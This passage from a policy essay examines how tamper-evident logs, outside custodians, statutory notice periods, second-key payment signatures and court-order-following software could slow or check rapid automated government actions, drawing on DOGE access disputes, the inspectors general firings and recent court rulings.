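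With only 100 possible hashes, it would be easy to find two texts that share one, so real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. A SHA-256 root is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes. The agency could still rewrite anything it had logged since sending the last root, so it should send roots often.

An outsider who holds only the log's root hash can detect a change but can't restore the original entries. If the agency erased its whole log, the outsider could prove that the log had existed but not what it contained. A court that wants to reverse 10,000 terminations therefore needs a full copy of the log.

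### A working precedent on the web

Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind. A browser trusts a website partly because an approved company has issued a certificate confirming the site's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, under which issuers submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees and get signed receipts. Chrome and Safari reject most public certificates that lack these receipts. In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that the security company Symantec had issued without permission.

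The browser's refusal is the feature most worth copying. A payment system could likewise reject any instruction to stop a benefit that came without a receipt from the outside log. An agency that skipped the log then could not stop the benefit through that system.

Public scrutiny is harder to arrange for benefit decisions than for certificates, because the decisions are private, whereas anyone can search a public log for false certificates. The agency could instead print a receipt for the log entry on each person's notice. If 10,000 people held receipts, the agency would struggle to rewrite the log unnoticed.

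A government would also need a spare log. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, left one certificate log permanently inconsistent, and its operator had to retire it.

### Events that never reach the log

These measures can prove that nobody changed an entry after the outsider received the root, but not that the entry was true or that the agency logged everything that mattered. An official could choose the targets with a chatbot on his own phone and then type in the list himself. Another could open a file and approve it without reading it.

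Monitoring software also misses events it isn't set up to detect. Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026) reports that a DOGE associate at the Treasury sent unencrypted information on foreign aid payments to two colleagues at another agency without approval. The Treasury's monitoring tools didn't track or block this, partly because the department hadn't set them up to look for data going to other government agencies. The department found out only when it examined his laptop after he had left. A copy of the tools' logs kept outside the department would have had the same gap.

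An auditor can detect some omissions from the log. If the software sends the outside log keeper an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, a missing entry shows that logging stopped, but not what happened in the meantime. An auditor can also compare the log with records that the agency doesn't control. If banks received 10,000 fewer payments this month and the log accounts for only 9,600 of them, the other 400 stopped for reasons that weren't logged.

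### The allegations at the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) handles complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions. On 14 April 2025 Daniel Berulis, one of its IT staff, sent Congress a declaration about DOGE. According to NPR (2025), he said colleagues had told him that DOGE staff demanded accounts with almost unrestricted power to read, copy and alter data. When an IT employee suggested setting up the accounts so the agency could track activity on them, the IT staff were allegedly told to keep out of DOGE's way.

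Berulis also reported that someone had manually switched off monitoring and alerts. He saw data leave the case management system, followed by a large spike in traffic leaving the network. According to Michigan Public, his disclosure described a deleted cloud account with "DogeSA" in its name. He told NPR that he couldn't attest to what DOGE wanted or was doing with the data.

The NLRB's spokesman, Tim Bearese, denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said an internal investigation had found no breach. The White House said DOGE's staff had been "extremely public and transparent".

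Investigators have so far reported only on the period after the complaint. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the agency. They requested access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins to their network accounts. GAO left the earlier period to the NLRB's inspector general. Whistleblower Aid, which represents Berulis, objected that this excluded everything he had described.

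The agency confirmed the inspector general's investigation in May 2025 and cited it when refusing a reporter's records requests, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. The investigation was still going on in July 2026, 15 months after the complaint, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

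The same article claims that the NLRB eliminated the records of what DOGE staff had accessed and when. GAO describes a narrower loss. In August 2025 the NLRB deleted the two employees' accounts on the personnel systems, so GAO couldn't verify what those accounts would have let them do. One of the two employees was nominally able to create accounts for other users and purge documents. But the main network accounts remained, and GAO used their logs to check for sign-ins. The NLRB created all these accounts after Berulis complained, so neither GAO's finding nor the deletion helps show whether he was right about March.

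The NLRB's logging also had known weaknesses. In August 2025 an audit recommended that the agency log and track events as federal policy requires, and review whether staff with privileged accounts still needed them. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists both recommendations as outstanding at the end of March 2026.

If someone outside the agency had held a full copy of its logs from the beginning of March, investigators could probably have settled much of this in weeks. If the agency's denial is correct, the agency would have benefited most from that copy.

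### What records law already requires

The Federal Records Act of 1950 lets agencies destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. If somebody unlawfully destroys records, the agency's head must tell the Archivist of the United States, and the attorney general can sue to recover whatever can be recovered. A prompt used to select people for dismissal should normally count as a record. But an agency might treat it as a transitory working note, which it could delete once staff no longer needed it.

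When an agency reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must also stop deleting relevant evidence, a duty known as a litigation hold. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the agency only if the agency meant to deprive its opponent of it. An agency that carelessly lets a log expire faces milder measures.

M-21-31, the 2021 Office of Management and Budget memorandum that the NLRB's auditors cited, requires agencies to keep most security logs readily available for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. Agencies must also share the logs on request with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. These logs cover events such as sign-ins and network traffic. They may show that an account opened 10,000 files overnight, but not why it ended people's benefits.

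The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's other high-risk requirements. Six months is too short for many government disputes. About eight years after Robodebt began, Australia's royal commission was still uncovering its origins. In the United States, a better minimum would be six years, the time people have to bring a money claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

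The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires presidents to document their official decisions and preserve the records. The main recent change came on 1 April 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president no longer had to obey it. It argued that Congress's power over agencies doesn't extend to the president's own office. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) sets out a strong reply: the Supreme Court upheld a similar law on Richard Nixon's papers in 1977, and the Constitution separately lets Congress make rules for government property.

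On 20 May, Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the Presidential Records Act (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, says his order also covers the U.S. DOGE Service. In September, the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the order (Foretek, *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice*, 2026). The appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer hard at a hearing (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*) but do not appear to have ruled yet.

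The dispute matters for automated campaigns because the first instruction in the log may come from a presidential aide. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, suggests that Congress could fund an AI model for the president on the condition that enough prompts, outputs and logs are preserved to satisfy the Act. He acknowledges that a president's exchanges with the model would raise questions of executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some advice secret.

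### Choosing a custodian

| Custodian | Independence from the agency | Access | Secrecy | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Limited, since the president can remove most of them | Legal right to nearly all the agency's records | Used to confidential files | Can subpoena outsiders but can't give the agency orders |
| Government Accountability Office | Strong, since it works for Congress | Has to request records | Used to confidential files | Can sue for records, which is slow |
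| National Archives | Limited, since the president can remove the Archivist | Usually receives records long after the event | Long experience of restricted records | Depends on the attorney general |
| Court | Strong | Only when somebody has sued | Can seal files | Can order disclosure and punish refusal |
| Contractor | Depends on who pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | None |

Inspectors general are close enough to an agency to understand its systems, but recent evidence raises doubts about their independence and resources. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that those at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of this fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. The new inspector general at Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary.

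Small agencies have even less capacity. The inspector general's office at the National Labor Relations Board has six staff posts, and the agency accepted a $600,000 cut to the office, which had asked for $2.3 million. The office reviewed the audit work of its counterpart at the National Endowment for the Humanities and gave it a draft rating of "fail", which the counterpart is contesting.

GAO is more independent, but it often depends on the executive's cooperation. When it asked the Executive Office of the President for DOGE staff's training records and financial disclosures, it got no response (GAO). A custodian that receives each log entry automatically wouldn't have to request the logs.

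Holding a full log outside the executive branch could also be challenged as unconstitutional. In Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), the Supreme Court gave weight to Nixon's papers staying with archivists inside the executive branch. The National Archives, which is part of that branch, would therefore be the legally safest place to keep the log's contents, though not the most independent.

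Splitting the job would avoid much of this conflict. The agency could send the roots to GAO, a court and a public website, since a well-designed root reveals nothing about anybody. The National Archives could store the full log in encrypted form, with a court holding the key. Adding the inspector general as another custodian would help less than it seems, because the president can usually remove both the inspector general and the Archivist.

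### A log that is itself a target

A full log of benefit decisions would contain incomes, addresses and medical evidence, so a single breach would expose them all. Fraudsters could study the log to learn what triggers an investigation. If several agencies used the same store, officials might also be tempted to search across it, reviving the concern Congress had in 1988 about a national data bank. Each agency's log should therefore have its own key, and the custodian should record every search.

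Detailed logs can also expose staff. Berulis gathered his evidence by looking at network activity, and a log of who viewed what could help an agency identify the next employee who does the same. A rule allowing only a court or an inspector general to see the names of staff who viewed files would reduce that risk.

A hash can reveal the contents of a log entry if they are easy to guess. If an entry contains only a case number and the words "benefit ended", an outsider with its hash could hash those words with every possible case number until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the number stays secret.

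To erase personal data without breaking the log, the agency can encrypt each person's details with a separate key, calculate the hashes from the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The details then become unreadable, but the hashes still match. Destroying a key too early would also erase the evidence, so the agency shouldn't hold the only copy of the key.

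## Enforcing a delay against the executive that runs the system

A log kept outside an agency can prove that officials skipped a notice period, but it can't make them wait. A hold queue can't guarantee a delay either, because the agency that administers the payment software can tell an engineer to switch the hold off. A statute doesn't fully solve this problem, since the executive branch carries out the statutes. Rozenshtein lists several restrictions that Congress could place on government AI, but warns that the executive could have them "interpreted narrowly or ignored".

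In the first week of his second term, President Trump ignored a 30-day notice period that protected the government's own watchdogs.

### The inspectors general

The president may remove the inspectors general of the main departments, but the Inspector General Act requires him to notify Congress 30 days beforehand. In his first term, Trump dismissed some of them without giving any reason beyond lost confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the notice to include "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to the legal news site Law & Crime.

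On 24 January 2025, Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes how a White House office told them of their removal in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

Eight of them sued on 12 February, and Judge Ana Reyes declined to reinstate them immediately. The Justice Department argued that the notice rule didn't limit the president's power to remove them because the rule was in a separate sentence of the Act, with "no grammatical connection" to the sentence on removal (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). Trump nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies while the case went on.

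Reyes ruled on 24 September, 243 days after the emails. She found that Trump had violated the Act but refused to reinstate anyone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she wrote that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. At a hearing in March, she had pointed out that he could put them on leave during the notice period. Government Executive quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

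The court docket listed no appeal as of 22 July 2026. Reyes had put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court decided a related case, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. After 18 months, the inspectors general had a finding that the president had broken the law, but they had not been reinstated or received back pay.

The ruling left presidents little reason to obey the 30-day notice rule. A president who ignores it can act immediately, and the worst a court is likely to do is impose the 30-day wait afterward. If back pay covered only the missed notice period, an inspector general earning $200,000 a year would receive about $16,400, paid by taxpayers.

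A statute could fix this by making a removal ineffective until 30 days after valid notice. Under that rule, if Trump had given notice on the day of the ruling, each inspector general would have been owed 273 days' pay, or about $150,000. A right to keep working until the removal took effect would matter more, because an audit office needs its head present.

The rule also protected Congress, which lost its 30 days to object. Some senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general, but Congress wasn't a party to the case. When the president may lawfully make a decision anyway, a notice period mainly gives other people time to argue about it and publicise it. Benefits are different, because a woman who still qualifies for her payments should keep them after the 30 days. If the agency stops them without notice, she loses a month's money and the chance to prove her case.

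The Supreme Court treated a lack of notice much more seriously when Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) held that his social media post gave her neither notice nor an opportunity to respond, so the removal was void. Cook kept her job under a preliminary injunction. The law allows the president to remove a governor only for cause, so a hearing could change the outcome. But the Court did not fully define "cause", and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that Trump could try again.

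### Two officials for each payment

The federal government already divides control of payments between two officials. A certifying officer at the agency that owes the money confirms that the amount is correct and the payment is legal. A disbursing officer, who for most civilian agencies works at the Treasury, checks that the request is properly certified and sends the money. Under the U.S. Code, a certifying officer who approves an illegal payment can be personally liable to repay it. The officer can ask the head of GAO for a ruling before signing.

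This system is designed to prevent improper spending. It does much less to prevent an agency from wrongly withholding money, because either official can stop a payment by doing nothing. Enforcing a waiting period on benefits would require the opposite default, with regular payments continuing until both officials had approved a stop.

The dispute over the Treasury's payment systems in early 2025 showed how much the division depends on the people involved. When DOGE staff sought access, David Lebryk, the senior career official there, resisted. He reportedly argued that the Treasury had no authority to stop a payment another agency had certified. His superiors put him on leave, he retired at the end of January, and DOGE staff got access.

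The Treasury told Congress that this access was read-only. Officials later admitted in court that they had mistakenly given one DOGE associate the power to change data in a payment system, although they said he hadn't used it. Nineteen states sued on 7 February, and a judge restricted access the next day. So the division of duties caused some delay and alerted outsiders, but it didn't stop the administration from replacing the official who objected.

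### A second key, a contractor or a spending condition

A second key would put part of the control outside the agency. The payment system would keep paying a benefit until it received a stop instruction digitally signed by both the agency and an outside timekeeper. The timekeeper's software would sign automatically if its copy of the log showed that the agency had sent notice at least 30 days earlier and that no court had blocked the cutoff. It wouldn't check whether the person deserved the benefit.

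A single timekeeper could block lawful actions by going offline. The system could instead require signatures from any two of three timekeepers. If each were available 99% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than two would be available about 0.03% of the time.

Deciding who should hold the keys is harder, though court clerks may be the safest choice. The president can dismiss most senior officials in the executive branch. GAO works for Congress, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't give executive power to GAO's head, because Congress controls his removal. There is a good argument that a timekeeper that checks only a date exercises no executive power, but courts don't appear to have ruled on such a system.

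The Federal Reserve is an appealing alternative because it already handles federal payments and the president can't dismiss its governors at will, but policing benefit decisions might put that protection at risk. The Supreme Court protected the governors because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes the dissenting justices' complaint that nobody knows how closely the Reserve must follow that tradition to keep its protection.

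The agency could install payment software that requires only one signature, no matter who holds the second key. That would probably take weeks of programming and testing, and more people would have to know about it than if an administrator changed a setting.

A contractor could build the delay into the AI service it sells, so the agency's staff couldn't remove it. But the government, as the customer, can threaten to take its business elsewhere. The research agenda in Lawfare lists attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards among the current strains on the American system. An agency can also avoid the contractor by running an open model on its own computers. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered them deferred resignation, and that Meta couldn't refuse because the model was open source.

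A contractor's veto has its own legitimacy problem. If a company could stop a government programme whenever it thought the law required it to, voters could not remove the people making that decision. A fixed delay that Congress wrote into the contract requirements would be easier to defend.

Congress could also enforce the delay through a condition on funding. DiNapoli points out that most restrictions on government AI come from executive orders or agency directives, which the president doesn't legally have to follow. Congress could bar agencies from spending any money on software that stops benefits less than 30 days after notice, a condition like the one he suggests for presidential records.

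This would use the two-official system well, because the agency has to pay for the software. Suppose a contractor bills the agency $2 million a month for a system that ignores the delay. A certifying officer who approved the bill could be personally liable for an illegal payment. She couldn't realistically repay $2 million, but the liability would give her a strong reason to refuse the bill or ask GAO for a ruling.

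The administration could respond with a Justice Department opinion that the payment is lawful. The Lawfare agenda warns that such opinions increasingly give officials effective immunity for doubtful actions. Spending conditions also don't cover free software, and people harmed by a breach may be unable to sue. The Supreme Court took a similar view of private suits in the foreign aid case.

### Congress's power to prescribe a delay

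Any of these designs could face the objection that Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so Congress can't let someone else decide when he may use it. The Supreme Court strengthened this objection on 29 June 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that officials under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will. The Court struck down a law that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

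Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, argued that Congress could reasonably require removals to be for certain causes and "through certain processes". The Court rejected that test because it would let Congress take control of most departments. This makes the inspectors general's notice period less secure. But the Court didn't decide whether Congress may require notice alone, without limiting the president's reasons, and Reyes didn't settle the question either.

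A waiting period before an agency ends a benefit or cancels a grant is legally much more secure, because it regulates how the agency treats the public and doesn't limit whom the president may dismiss. The president could replace the official who sends the notices, but a 30-day wait would still apply. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act.

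The president's lawyers could reply that a long enough delay amounts to a veto. *Slaughter* quotes Alexander Hamilton's praise for "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" in the executive. A two-year wait before every grant cancellation would take up half a presidential term, and a court might well see it as an attempt to block the president's policies. A thirty-day wait would be much easier to defend, particularly with an exception for emergencies. A delay on military action, pardons or other powers that the Constitution gives directly to the president would be harder to defend than one on benefits, which exist only because Congress created them.

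Dismissals of ordinary federal employees fall somewhere in between. On 16 July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, without advance notice, in an email that cited Article II. Federal law requires cause, notice and a chance to respond. In its defence, the department argued that Congress can't restrict the removal of prosecutors because they exercise powers that belong to the president alone.

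Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, rejected this argument. He relied on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court rulings that allow Congress to restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under more senior officials. He held that a lower court can't treat those rulings as overturned just because later decisions cast doubt on them. According to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*, the department had tried to send the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but Furman kept it because the dismissal rested on the Constitution, not civil service law.

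Furman's ruling came 467 days after the dismissal. He awarded Comey back pay and retroactive reinstatement only until 20 December 2025, when she had apparently accepted another job. The department plans to appeal, and her free speech claim is still open (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Illegally Fired Prosecutor in Epstein-Maxwell Cases, Judge Rules*). A similar case can go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Until a higher court decides, the notice period for dismissals is valid in Furman's court but uncertain elsewhere.

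Congress could also slow a commission by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before it can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. On a five-member commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the minority. These rules delay an action only if they apply to the body that takes it. The Merit Systems Protection Board only reviews actions, so its loss of a quorum delayed employees' appeals but not their dismissals.

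The president can also veto new restrictions, so Congress would probably need either a two-thirds majority in both houses or a president willing to limit his own power. Congress might have a better chance if it added the delay to a funding bill the president wants.

### Software that obeys court orders

A court order can take time to reach the people who run a payment system. If an agency is ending 1,000 benefits a day and its staff take two days to act on an order, 2,000 more people lose their payments. For a simple order to stop, conventional software could already make compliance automatic:

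1. The judge fills in a short form naming the agency, the type of action, the people covered and the order's end date.
2. The court clerk signs the form digitally and sends it to the outside timekeepers.
3. The timekeepers refuse to sign any stop instruction that the order covers, so payments continue.
4. The system sends the judge a count of the cases it has held and reports any attempt to get round the order.

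The judge would interpret the order by choosing the options on the form. A language model could read an ordinary written order instead, but the agency would control the model and its instructions. It could therefore steer the model towards a narrow reading. Rozenshtein adds that developers of "law-following AI" still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. If the form were unclear, the software should hold every case that might be covered until the judge clarified the form.

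The hardest part of the form to fill in would be who is covered. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue orders that protect people other than the plaintiffs. If 500 of the 10,000 people sue, someone has to match their names to the right records. The court could use the receipt printed on each plaintiff's notice to give the timekeepers that plaintiff's case number.

The real orders in the next table show how much software could have done.

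| Order | What software could do |
|---|---|
| Judge Jackson's suspension of the CFPB layoffs | Keep every employee's post and computer access active |
| The appeals court's permission for CFPB layoffs after a "particularized assessment" | Hold each layoff, but not reliably judge whether the assessment was genuine |
| Judge Chutkan's release of the climate grants | Pay immediately, before the appeals court could suspend the order |
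| Judge McMahon's ban on cancelling the NEH grants again on similar grounds | Flag new cancellations for a person to compare with the old ones |

The climate grants show why making all compliance automatic is dangerous. If software had paid out the billions at once, the appeals court would have had little left to preserve. Automatic compliance is therefore safer for orders that pause an action than for orders that make a large or irreversible change. Restoring someone's regular benefit is a reasonable exception, because each payment is small and a delay can do serious harm.

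Officials also need a way to override the system, for instance if the court's computers fail or a hacker sends a false order. The override should require approval from two named officials, last no more than a day and notify the judge immediately. An agency could still abuse the override, but it could no longer blame the breach on a slow email or a misunderstanding.

### Ranking the designs

The next table lists the designs from easiest to hardest to defeat. The order is a judgment and assumes that officials want to act quickly and would rather not openly defy a court.

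| Design | What an unwilling executive has to do | Whether outsiders would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold inside the agency's software | Tell an administrator to change a setting | Probably not |
| Executive order or agency directive | Waive or revoke it | Only if it publishes the change |
| Statutory notice with a weak remedy | Ignore it and argue in court later | Yes, but too late to stop the action |
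| Contractor's control | Pressure the company, replace it or use an open model | Sometimes, if the company objects |
| Two officials for each payment | Replace whoever refuses | Sometimes, if the official speaks out |
| Spending condition | Find someone to certify the bill, or use free software | Yes, if auditors check the spending |
| Statute that makes early action void | Keep withholding payments until a court rules, then defy the judgment | Yes, because people know they haven't been paid |
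| Second key, with payments continuing by default | Rebuild the payment software or seize control of the timekeepers | Yes, usually within days |

A statute that makes early action void is probably the best place to start, since it needs no new technology and relies on existing courts. The second key is stronger because it blocks the action until someone removes it, but a badly designed one could stop lawful work across the government. Congress could test the second key on one benefit programme before extending it.

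Even the strongest design depends on officials obeying the courts. Judges can fine or jail people who ignore their orders, but the US marshals who would make the arrests work for the Justice Department.

An executive that needs more people to defeat a safeguard is also likely to take longer. Suppose it needs five people, each has a 20% chance of refusing, and each refusal causes a week's delay while the agency finds a replacement. If replacements are equally likely to refuse, the average delay is almost nine days. The CFPB's employees got a court order in less than a day. If an AI agent could change the payment software itself, the executive might need only one person to give the instruction.
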